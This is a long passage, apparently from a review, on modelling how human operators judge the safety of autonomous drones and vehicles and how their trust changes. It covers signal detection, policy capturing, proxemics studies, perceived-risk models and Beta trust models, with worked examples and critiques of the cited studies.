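*Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched an autonomous drone on a test rig that combined real hardware with simulation. The researchers disturbed the drone's motion by varying amounts and recorded whether participants triggered an emergency landing and how quickly they reacted. The strength of the disturbance significantly affected whether people intervened, but their reaction times did not differ notably. The researchers conclude that people judge the state of the drone and intervene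 once their sense of risk passes an implicit threshold.

The decisions fit that account, but the reaction times are less informative. In many laboratory tasks people decide faster when the evidence is stronger, so one might have expected quicker landings after strong disturbances. The reaction times also have a selection problem, because only participants who press the button have one. If only the most nervous participants react to a weak disturbance, they may be as quick as the average participant facing a strong one.

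The result also doesn't show that people intervened at the right moments, because a wobbling drone can be safe, as some of Khatiri and colleagues' drones were.

### Telling ability from caution

An operator who aborts many unsafe flights may be good at spotting danger, or may abort flights often, whether or not they are unsafe. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that every flight gives the operator some impression of danger, which is stronger on average for unsafe flights but varies from flight to flight. The operator aborts when the impression exceeds a personal threshold.

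The researcher first needs a rule for calling a flight unsafe, such as a simulated chance of loss above 5%. The hit rate *H* is the proportion of unsafe flights that the operator aborts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the proportion of safe flights that the operator aborts. Here is an invented case with 100 flights:

| | Aborted | Allowed to continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights | 14 | 6 | 20 |
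| Safe flights | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The hit rate is 14/20 = 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 8/80 = 0.10. If the impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread for safe and unsafe flights, then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 0.524 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.81

c = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½(0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The first quantity, d′, is the ability to tell safe flights from unsafe ones. It is 0 for someone who guesses, and here the average unsafe flight looks 1.81 standard deviations more dangerous than the average safe one. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive value means that the operator leans towards letting flights go on, and a negative value means a readiness to intervene.

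Whether this operator is too lenient depends on how much worse it is to miss an unsafe flight than to abort a safe one. With four safe flights for every unsafe one, a threshold of 0.38 is best if a miss is about twice as bad as a needless abort. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best threshold is about −0.51. An operator with the same d′ would then abort about 18 of the 20 unsafe flights and 28 of the 80 safe ones.

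The share of correct decisions would fall from 86% to about 71%, even though the decisions would be better given those costs. Someone who never aborts a flight would get 80% right. The percentage of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of an overseer when unsafe flights are rare.

The remedy also depends on which of the two numbers is the problem. An operator with a low d′ needs better information or training in what makes a flight dangerous, while one with a good d′ but an unsuitable threshold may only need to know the consequences of losing a drone and of aborting a mission.

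With only 20 unsafe flights, both numbers are uncertain. The 95% interval for this operator's d′ runs from about 1.1 to 2.5, and for c from just above 0 to about 0.7. If the operator had aborted all 20, the formula would give an infinite d′. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count of aborts and 1 to each count of flights.

Danger ratings can help check the assumption of equal spread. The researcher counts every rating of 6 or more as an abort, then every rating of 5 or more, and so on, and calculates d′ each time. If the assumption holds, the d′ values should be about the same.

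d′ also depends on which flights the researcher chose. Take the four routes from the previous section and count the two with an 11% chance of loss, one near and one far, as unsafe. An operator who aborts every near route and no far one has a hit rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5, so d′ is 0. In a set where the near routes are all unsafe and the far ones all safe, the same operator would seem to have perfect judgment.

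## Predicting from what the agent does

The simplest judgment models combine a few measured features of the agent's behaviour, such as distance from a hazard, closing speed, time spent exposed and smoothness of motion, into a predicted judgment. They either leave out the person judging or represent that person with one or two numbers.

### Capturing one judge's policy

Policy capturing is a regression on an expert's past judgments. The researcher shows the expert many cases, records a rating for each, and finds the weights that best reproduce those ratings from the features:

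ĵ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each weight *b* is the change in the predicted rating when one feature *x* rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Experts don't have to explain their reasoning, which helps because people often misjudge how much weight they give each feature.

Suppose an operator rates the danger of the four routes that crossed distance with risk. The ratings are invented:

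| Route | Closest distance | Exposed segments | Operator's rating | Actual chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, lower risk | 1 km | 1 | 4.1 | 4.0% |
| Near, higher risk | 1 km | 3 | 4.3 | 11.5% |
| Far, lower risk | 4 km | 4 | 1.4 | 3.9% |
| Far, higher risk | 4 km | 12 | 2.2 | 11.4% |

The near routes differ by two segments and 0.2 points, so each segment adds 0.1. The far routes differ by eight segments and 0.8 points, which gives the same weight. Subtracting the segments leaves 4 points at a distance of 1 km and 1 point at 4 km. One formula that fits is

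judged danger = 4/(closest distance in km) + 0.1 × exposed segments

The researcher can now predict how this operator will judge the original pair of routes, one passing 1 km from the threat with one exposed segment and the other staying 4 km away with ten:

near route: 4/1 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1

far route: 4/4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.0

The operator should find the near route about twice as dangerous as the far route, although the far route loses slightly more drones. With the same distance term, the far route would be predicted to seem more dangerous only if each exposed segment added more than a third of a point.

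The near route in the original pair has an 8% chance of loss, and the lower-risk near route in the table has a 4% chance. Both pass 1 km from the threat and have one exposed segment, so a model with only these two features must give them the same score, whatever its weights. To tell them apart, the model would need the chance of loss on each segment, which the operator's display may not show either.

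The shape of the distance term is also a guess. Both 5 − distance and 4/distance give 4 points at 1 km and 1 point at 4 km. But they give 3 and 2 points respectively at 2 km, and 4.5 and 8 at half a kilometre. A researcher has to include more distances to choose between them.

Real ratings are also noisier than these, so the researcher needs many more cases than features, and should show some cases twice to measure how consistent the expert is. Averaging the weights of several experts can also mislead. If half of them attend only to distance and half only to exposure, the averaged weights will include both features even though no expert used both.

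### How near people let a drone come

When a person stands near a drone, the drone is the hazard, and most models predict how near the person will let it come.

In *Mapping Safe Zones for Co-located Human-UAV Interaction*, Abioye, Bidgood and colleagues (2024) asked 18 students to sit behind a safety net while pilots flew a 45 cm drone towards and away from them. The students pressed a key whenever they felt uncomfortable. The researchers divided the space into zones of discomfort (closer than 200 cm), moderate discomfort (200 to 300 cm), and little or no discomfort (beyond 300 cm). With two drones in the air, each boundary moved out by 100 cm, though only five people took part in that test.

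This is a feature model with one feature and two steps, and it is coarser than the data. Of the 66 presses by students in one seating position, 64% came when the drone was within 200 cm, as did 55% of the 102 presses by students in the other. Up to 19% came when the drone was beyond 300 cm, in the zone that the researchers call safe. The percentages don't account for how long the drone spent at each distance, so they don't give the chance that someone feels uncomfortable at, say, 250 cm. The drone never came closer than 100 cm, and the researchers discarded four people's data because the flight paths were inconsistent.

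Some presses had little to do with the student's own distance from the drone. In one seating position, many came when the drone was close to the experimenter who was filming, and the researchers suspect that the students were worried about that person. Students also pressed more often with their backs to the drone. On the same path, presses rose from 11 to 27 in one seating position and from 16 to 28 in the other. Speed may explain part of this increase, because the pilots flew by hand and covered one stretch more than twice as fast when the students faced away.

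Comfortable distances also differ a lot between experiments. Abioye and colleagues cite one in which people let a 54 cm drone come as near as 65.5 cm, even though it was larger than the drone in their own experiment. They suggest the difference arose because their drone was flown by hand, which made its path less predictable. The tasks also differed. People in the earlier experiment said "stop" when the drone came too close, which probably takes more discomfort than pressing a key.

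In *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction*, Wögerbauer, von Castell and colleagues (2024) tested whether height affects how far people prefer to be from a drone. Twenty-eight people wore augmented-reality headsets, which add virtual objects to a view of the real room. Each person used a mouse wheel to move a virtual drone, a sphere 25 cm across, to a comfortable distance for talking with it. The average distance was 1.84 m, compared with about 1 m for talking to a human stranger.

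Wögerbauer and colleagues found that people kept drones above eye level further away than drones below it, at average distances of 1.93 m and 1.78 m. This is the opposite of what a popular theory of personal space as a bubble around the body would predict if the bubble were round, because a drone above the head could then come closer horizontally than one at chest height. In a second experiment, people kept a drone further away when it had human-like features.

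The standard deviation of the preferred distances was about 0.8 m, more than five times the difference in preferred distance between high and low drones. Knowing the person would therefore improve a prediction far more than knowing the drone's height. Participants also chose these distances for a conversation, so the distances may reflect politeness as well as fear.

In their master's thesis, *Modeling Human-Drone Proxemics in an Augmented Reality Environment*, Malm and Raimer (2026) modelled more directions of approach. They had 37 people in Sweden and 32 in Vietnam watch a virtual drone fly towards them at 0.445 m/s and indicate when it had come close enough. The drone approached from seven horizontal directions at each of three heights, for a total of 21 angles.

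The thesis fits a smooth surface to the stopping points, which Malm and Raimer call a "rubber bubble" because it can bulge or flatten in any direction. With horizontal angle *H* and vertical angle *V*, a simple version has the form

distance = *b*₀ + *b*₁*H* + *b*₂*V* + *b*₃*H*² + *b*₄*HV* + *b*₅*V*²

This is policy capturing with the stopping distance as the judgment and the angles as the features. Other versions add characteristics of the person, such as gender.

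Malm and Raimer conclude that the bubbles can represent a person's preferences in the area in front of them. They found that gender and culture show some promise as predictors, but that individual variation is the dominant factor. This is consistent with the wide spread Wögerbauer and colleagues found.

Malm and Raimer also tried polynomials up to the tenth degree. A tenth-degree polynomial in two angles has 66 coefficients, far more than 21 angles can determine, so it could match every tested angle and still be badly wrong between them. The drone's size and speed stayed the same, and it never approached from behind, so the bubbles can't predict the effect of changing its size or speed, or of an approach from behind.

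### A safety index with a personal parameter

If people differ so much, a model can give each of them a number of their own. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, do this for ground robots. They calculate a safety index from the robot's distance and closing speed, then bend it with a personal parameter, ρ (rho):

index = [(*d* − *s* × *v*²/(2*A*) − *D*min)/(*D*max − *D*min)]^ρ

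Here *d* is the distance between the robot and the person, *v* is their relative speed, and *A* is the robot's maximum deceleration. The term *v*²/(2*A*) is the distance the robot needs to stop. The sign *s* is +1 when the two are approaching each other and −1 when they are moving apart. *D*min is the closest distance allowed, for which the researchers suggest 0.46 m, and *D*max is a distance that counts as fully safe, such as 3.7 m. The index runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the formula clips values outside that range to 0 or 1.

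Take a robot that is 2 m away and approaching at 0.75 m/s, and assume that it can brake at 1 m/s². It needs about 0.28 m to stop, so the expression in square brackets is (2 − 0.28 − 0.46)/3.24 ≈ 0.39. The same moment then has a different index for different people:

| ρ | Index |
|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.15 |

A low ρ describes someone who tolerates closeness, and a high ρ describes someone who wants more space.

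Pandey and colleagues estimated ρ in a simulated medical evacuation with 61 participants, mostly students. A robot drove an 11 m route to collect a casualty and bring them to an ambulance. Thirty-one participants played casualties and rode on the robot, while the other 30 stood by and watched. Each person experienced six trips: two with the robot driving itself slowly, two with it driving itself fast and two with a hidden human operator. After each trip, participants rated their safety. The researchers then found the ρ that brought the index closest to each person's ratings of one part of the trip.

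The average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders. Casualties rated their overall safety lower, at an average of 4.23 out of 7 compared with 5.46 for bystanders, although Pandey and colleagues interpret the lower ρ to mean that casualties felt safer. The casualties' ρ was probably lower because the robot came right up to them. At that distance, the formula gives a very low index unless ρ is small, so even a lukewarm rating produces a low ρ. The parameter describes how safe people feel given how close the robot is, so a person with a low ρ may still feel less safe than one with a high ρ.

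The fitted index correlated with the overall safety ratings at 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for casualties, or 20% and 26% of the variation. Even this modest fit may overstate how well the model predicts. Because ρ is estimated from each person's own ratings, people who rate everything as safe get a high index and presumably also give high overall ratings, so the two could correlate even if nobody paid attention to distance or speed. A fairer test would estimate ρ from some of a person's trips and predict their ratings of the others, which the experiment did not do.

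The index also moved in the wrong direction over time. From the first trial to the second, the casualties' average rating of the robot's approach rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, while their average index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Pandey and colleagues report, based on the index, that casualties felt less safe with repetition, but the casualties reported feeling safer, and their answers should take precedence.

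More generally, the formula cannot represent two people who disagree about which of two moments is safer. Changing ρ changes how safe each moment is rated, but raising numbers between 0 and 1 to a positive power never changes their order. To represent someone who minds a fast approach more than a close one, the formula would need a separate weight for speed.

### Perceived risk on the road

Researchers have developed more elaborate feature models for driving, where speed matters at least as much as distance. He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, compare four of them. The simplest is a regression from their own earlier simulator experiment, which had 18 events in which a car merged ahead of the participant and braked. It predicts the participant's rating of the event from 0 to 10:

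risk = 9.384 − 2.473 ln(*gap*) − 0.038*Y* − 0.201*B* + 0.470*G*

The gap is the smallest distance to the car in front, in metres. *Y* is the number of years the participant has held a licence. *B* is the other car's hardest braking, written as a negative acceleration, and *G* is 1 for women and 0 for men. For a man who has held a licence for ten years, a gap of 10 m and braking of 5 m/s² give a predicted rating of 4.3. If the gap shrinks to 5 m, the prediction rises to 6.0. Because of the logarithm, halving any gap adds 1.7 points.

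This is policy capturing applied to a group of drivers. It leaves out closing speed, so it can't distinguish a car following a lorry at a steady 20 m from one 20 m behind and about to hit it, if the lorry brakes equally hard in both cases.

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, include speed by modelling the area ahead of the car. Their "driver's risk field" represents the driver's belief about how likely something is to happen at each point on the road. Multiplying that belief by the consequence at each point, and adding up the results, gives the perceived risk. For straight driving, He and colleagues write the field as

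*p*(*x*, *y*) = *h* × exp(−*y*²/(2σ²))

*h* = *s*(*x* − *vt*)²

σ = *mx* + *c*

where *x* is the distance ahead, *y* is the distance to the side, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is how many seconds ahead the driver looks. The constants *s*, *m* and *c* set the field's steepness, how quickly it widens and its width at the car. The field is strongest straight ahead and fades towards the sides. It also fades with distance, reaching zero at *vt*.

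Speed therefore extends the field further ahead. If a driver looks three seconds ahead, the field reaches 60 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. For an obstacle 30 m straight ahead, *h* rises from 900*s* to 3,600*s*, so driving 50% faster quadruples the perceived risk.

Kolekar and colleagues fitted the field to a simulator experiment in which one of 77 obstacles suddenly appeared in front of the car. Participants steered around it and gave a number for how much steering it required. The researchers then connected the field to a controller that keeps perceived risk below a threshold. The resulting behaviour agreed with published findings on human driving in seven scenarios, including overtaking and oncoming traffic. This is good evidence about how people drive, but weaker evidence about how passengers will rate a car they can't steer.

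*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) describes a related model in which each driver makes a new plan only when the perceived probability of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. Two drivers can therefore perceive the same risk and act differently, much as two overseers can be equally able to spot danger but differ in how readily they intervene. The simulated drivers merged plausibly, but Siebinga and colleagues left a quantitative comparison with human drivers for later.

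Another of the models that He and colleagues compare multiplies the energy of a possible crash by its probability. For a moving vehicle nearby, the perceived risk is

risk = ½*M*β²(Δ*v*)² × *p*

where *M* is the mass of the participant's car, β is the other vehicle's share of the two vehicles' total mass, Δ*v* is their relative speed and *p* is the driver's estimate of the collision probability. Doubling the relative speed quadruples the risk if *p* stays the same. The answer is in joules and can reach 30,000 in stable motorway driving, so the researcher also has to work out how joules translate into ratings.

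He and colleagues' own model starts from a theory that people feel at risk when the driving task becomes difficult. It asks how hard a collision would be to avoid:

risk = avoidance difficulty × speed weight

The avoidance difficulty is the change in velocity, by braking and steering, needed to put the car on a safe course. It allows for unexpected moves by the other vehicle and imprecise control of the participant's own car. The speed weight increases with the car's own speed, because a crash at higher speed would be worse. This model does distinguish the two cars behind the lorry, since the one closing in has to lose much more speed.

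He et al. tested the four models on people's ratings of two sets of events, one with merging cars and one with obstacles to avoid. Their own model generally had the smallest errors, detected risky events best and followed the trends in the ratings most closely, but it took longer to compute. Because they were testing their own model, a test by another team would be more convincing.

A newer, much larger study, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected 141,628 ratings of short motorway clips from 2,164 people. The researchers trained a neural network to predict perceived risk from the vehicles' motion and compared it with two physics-based models on events left out of the training. They report that the network predicted perceived risk robustly in these events.

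People rated only the most dangerous moment of each clip, so the researchers first reconstructed how perceived risk rose and fell between the ratings. The network predicted this reconstructed risk rather than the ratings themselves. To reconstruct it, the researchers placed pulses with a quick rise and a slow decline at the scripted times of each manoeuvre, then adjusted their heights to match the ratings.

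The researchers checked this method using ratings from 25 people who had continuously reported their perceived risk in a driving simulator. They kept only the peak of each six-second segment and the two end points, then reconstructed the rest of the curve. Across nine events, the average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average rank correlation was 0.72. This supports the reconstruction for one kind of event, in which a car merges and brakes hard. But filling in a curve between known ratings is easier than predicting the ratings from the cars' motion.

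The network weighted cues of conflict between the vehicles more heavily when perceived risk was rising, and cues of stability more heavily when perceived risk was falling. A formula with fixed weights would miss this change. But people may not shift their attention in the same way. Some of the shift may also come from the reconstruction, since the researchers built a quick rise and a slow decline into the curves.

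The same work shows why exposure time is easy to miss. If two clips have the same peak risk, a rating of the most dangerous moment can't distinguish them, even when one has a much longer period of moderate risk. An overall rating may not help much, because earlier research cited there found that people judge past experiences heavily by striking moments and less by duration. An operator who judges drone routes this way would give little weight to the number of exposed segments.

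### Unfamiliar manoeuvres and hidden threats

A feature model can give absurd answers outside the range of its data. The driving regression predicts that a man with ten years' experience would give a rating of −0.7, on a scale that starts at 0, for a gap of 60 m and gentle braking of 2 m/s². In the continuous-time version, He and colleagues restrict the model to gaps below 33 m and braking between 2 and 8 m/s². Someone who applies the formula outside those ranges may not notice the problem if the answer looks reasonable.

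A wider range of data would fix that, but a new kind of manoeuvre may require a feature that the model lacks. The regression assumes that a merging car causes no perceived risk until it enters the participant's lane. A car that drifted towards the line and back would therefore add nothing to the prediction, even if it alarmed the passenger. The neural network's test used unfamiliar events, but they all came from the same four kinds of motorway encounter as its training data. Its success is evidence that it can handle harder braking, for instance, but not a car reversing towards the participant.

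A drone might stop 10 km from the nearest known threat, turn around twice and fly back the way it came. The route formula would give it a danger score of only 0.4, because it stays far from threats and no segment of its route is exposed. But an operator might suspect that an opponent is jamming the drone's navigation and abort the flight.

Hidden threats cause a different problem, because the researcher may have information that the operator lacks. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stands 1 km from the far route but does not appear on the operator's display. If the researcher takes the closest distance from the simulator, which contains the launcher, the formula gives 4/1 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.0, even before adding any new exposed segments. The operator sees only the known threat 4 km away and should judge the danger to be 2.0. To predict the operator's judgment, the researcher has to calculate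 the features from what the display showed at the time. The prediction will then match the operator's judgment but leave out the danger from the launcher.

Driving models often ignore errors in perception. The regression by He and colleagues, for example, assumes that drivers accurately perceive the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicles around them. That is a reasonable approximation for a driver watching a car directly ahead in daylight, but not for a drone operator whose map updates late or shows a threat where it was an hour ago.

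The operator may also know about a danger that the map doesn't show. Someone who lost a drone in the same valley yesterday may refuse the far route, while a colleague with the same display approves it. The formula gives 2.0 for both, and changing its weights for distance or exposure can't make it predict different judgments, because the route is the same and the two operators differ only in what they remember.

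## Predicting how trust changes with experience

To predict different decisions from these two operators, a model must track what each has seen the agent do. Most such models predict an operator's trust in the agent rather than their judgment of a route, though trust affects whether they approve the route. The models below represent trust as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and update it after each task.

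### Two earlier models

One approach is to start from the person's previous trust and adjust it for what has just happened. Lee and Moray did this in 1992 with operators of a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant, where a pump sometimes failed. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, give an equation that amounts to this:

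trust(*t*) = φ₁ × trust(*t* − 1) + *A*₁ × [performance(*t*) + φ₂ × performance(*t* − 1)] + *A*₂ × [fault(*t*) + φ₃ × fault(*t* − 1)] + noise

Here *t* is the trial number, and the researcher estimates the other constants from the operators' ratings. If φ₁ is 0.8, a change in trust shrinks by a fifth with each new trial, so the effect of old events fades. Because the model is linear, a fault lowers trust by the same amount whether the operator has seen three trials or three hundred. The equation also allows predictions below 0 or above 1.

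OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, also uses the person's actions to estimate trust. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it as part of a project on teams in which a supervisor occasionally takes over from a robot. OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden quantity and assigns a probability to each possible level. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) explains that it estimates the level from the robot's performance, the person's interventions, reports that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and occasional ratings. For instance, if a supervisor takes over from a robot that is performing well, OPTIMo assigns a higher probability to low levels of trust.

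### Trust as a running count

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang take a simpler approach in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. Their model keeps two totals for each person, α for good experience with the agent and β for bad. Trust after each task follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves that cover only the numbers between 0 and 1:

trust ~ Beta(α, β)

The prediction is the average of this distribution:

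predicted trust = α/(α + β)

A success adds a weight *w*⁺ to α, and a failure adds a weight *w*⁻ to β. If *D* is the sum α + β before the task, trust changes by the following amounts:

rise after a success = (α + *w*⁺)/(*D* + *w*⁺) − α/*D* = *w*⁺β/[*D*(*D* + *w*⁺)]

fall after a failure = α/*D* − α/(*D* + *w*⁻) = *w*⁻α/[*D*(*D* + *w*⁻)]

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three findings from earlier experiments. Trust depends on its previous level, because the totals carry over. Failures usually change trust more than successes do, which happens here when *w*⁻ is larger than *w*⁺ and the two totals are similar. Trust also stabilizes with experience, because each new event changes the average less as *D* grows.

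In an invented example, an operator starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and weights each success by 1 and each failure by 3.

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 6/10 = 0.600 |
| Five successes | 11 | 4 | 11/15 ≈ 0.733 |
| One failure | 11 | 7 | 11/18 ≈ 0.611 |
| Eight more successes | 19 | 7 | 19/26 ≈ 0.731 |
| A ninth success | 20 | 7 | 20/27 ≈ 0.741 |

The failure undoes almost all the trust gained from the first five successes, and the operator has to see nine more successes before trust passes its level before the failure.

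The size of the starting totals matters as well as their ratio, because large totals describe a person whose opinion is already settled. An operator who starts with 6 and 4 and one who starts with 60 and 40 both have a trust of 0.60, but a failure lowers the first operator's trust to 6/13, or about 0.46, and the second's only to 60/103, or about 0.58.

If the agent succeeds with a constant probability *r*, predicted trust approaches a limit:

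*r* × *w*⁺/[*r* × *w*⁺ + (1 − *r*) × *w*⁻]

With the weights in the example, trust in an agent that succeeds 90% of the time approaches 0.75, and trust in one that succeeds 70% of the time approaches 0.44. Trust approaches the success rate *r* only if the two weights are equal. If an operator gives failures more weight, their trust will therefore remain below the agent's success rate, however long they watch it. That may be sensible if failures have serious consequences.

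A less plausible consequence is that the order of events makes no difference. Suppose one drone fails ten times and then succeeds 30 times, while another succeeds 30 times and then fails ten times. The operator in the example has a predicted trust of 36/70, or about 0.51, in both cases. Most people would presumably put more trust in the drone that improved. Lee and Moray's equation can represent this because it gives older events less weight.

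To fit the model to a person, the researcher estimates four numbers: the two starting totals and the two weights. The researcher looks for values that make the person's trust ratings most probable. A new user has given few ratings, so the researcher also favours values that were common among earlier users, and revises the estimates after each new rating.

### The test with four drones

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people from the threat-detection experiment with four simulated drones. Each person completed 100 trials and rated their trust after every one. The researchers set aside one person at a time and learned the typical values from the other 38. They then predicted that person's later ratings from the first ten and every tenth one after that.

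They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, a typical size of miss that counts large misses more heavily:

| Model | Average error on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.072 |
| Lee and Moray's time-series model | 0.101 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 |

The Beta model was significantly more accurate than either rival. However, Guo and Yang modified the rivals so that all three models used only the drones' performance history. This removed OPTIMo's information about interventions, which is one of its main attractions. The test shows that the Beta model makes better use of a record of successes and failures, but the full OPTIMo might do better where supervisors often take over.

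Predicting that trust stays at its last reported value would have been a useful extra comparison. Most participants' trust settled after the early trials, so this rule might have been hard to improve on.

The Beta model predicted trust more accurately when people were asked for ratings more often. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25. A longer training period helped less, with an error of 0.068 after 40 initial ratings and 0.076 after five. For a busy operator, a short training session and an occasional request for a rating may be enough.

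*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust in AI systems, includes a way to estimate trust without interrupting the operator. It uses a Beta distribution based on whether people accept or reject what the system offers, but busy people may accept advice without checking it. The starting value comes from a questionnaire whose scoring oddly gives more risk-averse people higher initial trust.

### Differences between people

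Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" reported trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. But one of the two measures they used to sort participants was the model's prediction error, so people were classed as "Bayesian decision makers" partly because the model predicted their trust well.

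Most participants in that experiment gave failures more weight than successes. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, looked for the same asymmetry in 51 people supervising a simulated robot swarm. The swarm searched a 50 km square for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors better, and they reported whenever their trust rose or fell.

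The model predicts trust with one linear equation when the swarm is finding survivors faster than its long-term average and another when it is slower. The researchers grouped people by how much of their trust carried over from one moment to the next under each equation. About 33% lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, 8% did the opposite, and 59% gained and lost it at roughly the same rate.

The asymmetry may be more common than these figures suggest. Even in the 59% group, bad periods had more effect, with a fitted weight on performance of 24.2 when the swarm was doing worse than average and 8.9 when it was doing better. The "quick to lose" group is harder to interpret because its weights on performance were negative, meaning that better performance lowered predicted trust. This doesn't fit the description of the group as especially sensitive to failure.

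Williams and colleagues also found that two of the three group models had a smaller worst-case error than the personal models, which they attribute to overfitting in the personal models. Each personal model was trained on a single session, and some people responded differently in the next one. The comparison may favor the group models, though. If the worst case for each group came only from its own members, a group with 8% of the participants was less likely to include someone very unpredictable.

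### What a colleague reports

An operator may also hear about a drone from someone else. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extend the Beta model to teams by adding this indirect experience to the same two totals. Suppose that a colleague reports more trust in the drone than the operator has. The operator's α then grows by

weight for good reports × trust in the colleague × (colleague's trust − operator's trust)

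If the colleague reports less trust, β grows in the same way, with a separate weight for bad reports and the difference reversed.

In an invented example, the operator with totals of 11 and 4 has a trust of 0.73 in the drone, and a colleague reports a trust of 0.40. If the operator's trust in the colleague is 0.8 and the weight for bad reports is 5, β grows by 5 × 0.8 × 0.333, or about 1.33, where 0.333 is the gap between the two trust values before rounding. The operator's trust in the drone falls to 11/16.33, or about 0.67. The bad report lowers trust about half as much as seeing the drone fail.

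The formula has two odd consequences. If the colleague reports the same trust as the operator, the operator's trust doesn't change, although agreement might well make people more confident in their opinion. And if the colleague repeats the report of 0.40 without having seen the drone fly again, the operator's trust falls again, as if the repetition were new evidence.

Guo and colleagues fitted the model to 15 pairs of people, who worked with two simulated drones for 15 sessions. One drone detected threats with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%. In every session, each person searched ten locations with one drone and rated it. The partners then exchanged ratings, and each re-rated the drone their partner had used.

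| Model | Error for the 90% drone | Error for the 60% drone |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience only | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Own experience and colleague's reports | 0.057 | 0.082 |

These errors come from fitting ratings the model had already used, so they don't show how well it would predict new ones. The fuller model also has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone instead of four, and only 16 ratings to fit, so some of the improvement is unsurprising. Participants were also asked to reconsider a drone right after seeing their teammate's rating, which probably encouraged them to respond to it. A remark over the radio during a mission might have less influence.

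### When capability and strategy vary

Success rates also leave out how an agent does its work. An experiment by Dekarske and colleagues varied this separately from how much the agent achieved. Eighty people searched a hidden grid of 49 circles for "outliers" with a differently coloured centre. They couldn't check the whole grid in the 20 seconds they had, so they had a reason to use the count from an automated searcher working beside them.

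The searcher's capability determined whether it reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the outliers it found. Participants weren't told these percentages but could learn them, because each capability had its own colour. Its strategy was to sweep the grid in rows, wander at random or go straight to each outlier.

Everyone completed 63 trials in three blocks and rated their trust after each trial. For 42 people, the strategy stayed the same within a block while the capability changed between trials. For the other 38, the capability stayed the same within a block while the strategy changed.

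The researchers first predicted trust from the current searcher's capability alone. Adding a time-series component, which carries over information from earlier trials, reduced the error from 0.097 to 0.067 for people who saw capability change often, and from 0.062 to 0.048 for the others. Trust therefore seems to depend on recent searchers as well as the current one.

However, the time-series models did not transfer well between the two groups. The model fitted to the people who saw frequent changes in capability had an error of 0.067 on the other group, slightly worse than using capability alone. In the opposite direction, the error was 0.094, barely better than the 0.097 from capability alone. One likely reason is that everyone in a group saw the same trials in the same order, so a model could learn the pattern of that schedule instead of how memory affects trust. Dekarske and colleagues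 note strong cycles that came from the study's design.

These also appear to be errors in predicting each group's average trust. The standard errors of the capability-only model imply that a single person's rating typically differed from the prediction by about 0.3, on a scale that runs from that person's lowest rating to their highest. A model can therefore predict a group's average trust well but be of little use for predicting an individual operator's trust.

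The final models omit strategy because its effect was hard to separate statistically from that of capability. But an earlier analysis by two of the researchers found that people gave higher trust ratings to searchers with more legible strategies. The searcher that went straight to each outlier was very effective but looked much like the one that wandered at random. A drone that takes a strange but efficient path might also look random to people, and a count of its successes wouldn't reveal that.

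### One unreliable drone among four

When predicting trust in several drones, the researcher also has to decide whether a failure by one should lower trust in the others. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, by Mator and Piper, describes two theories. People may judge each drone by its own record (component-specific trust), or an error by one drone may lower their trust in all of them (system-wide trust). A 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice found that an error in one part of a system lowered trust in other parts.

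Mator, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their colleagues tested for it with experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager would point it out. At the end, the pilot rated each drone and chose one to attack a ground target.

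Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that a faulty drone did not significantly lower the 13 participating pilots' trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no significant difference either.

In the Beta model, a researcher could represent contagion by counting a fraction of each failure against the other drones. Suppose another drone has totals of 11 and 4, and a failure has a weight of 3. If half of the failure carries over, trust in that drone falls from 0.73 to 11/16.5, or about 0.67. The pilots' ratings suggest that the fraction is small, but 13 people are too few to rule out a moderate one, and Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication. The error was also mild and easy to attribute to one drone, so a crash with no obvious cause might spread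 more distrust.

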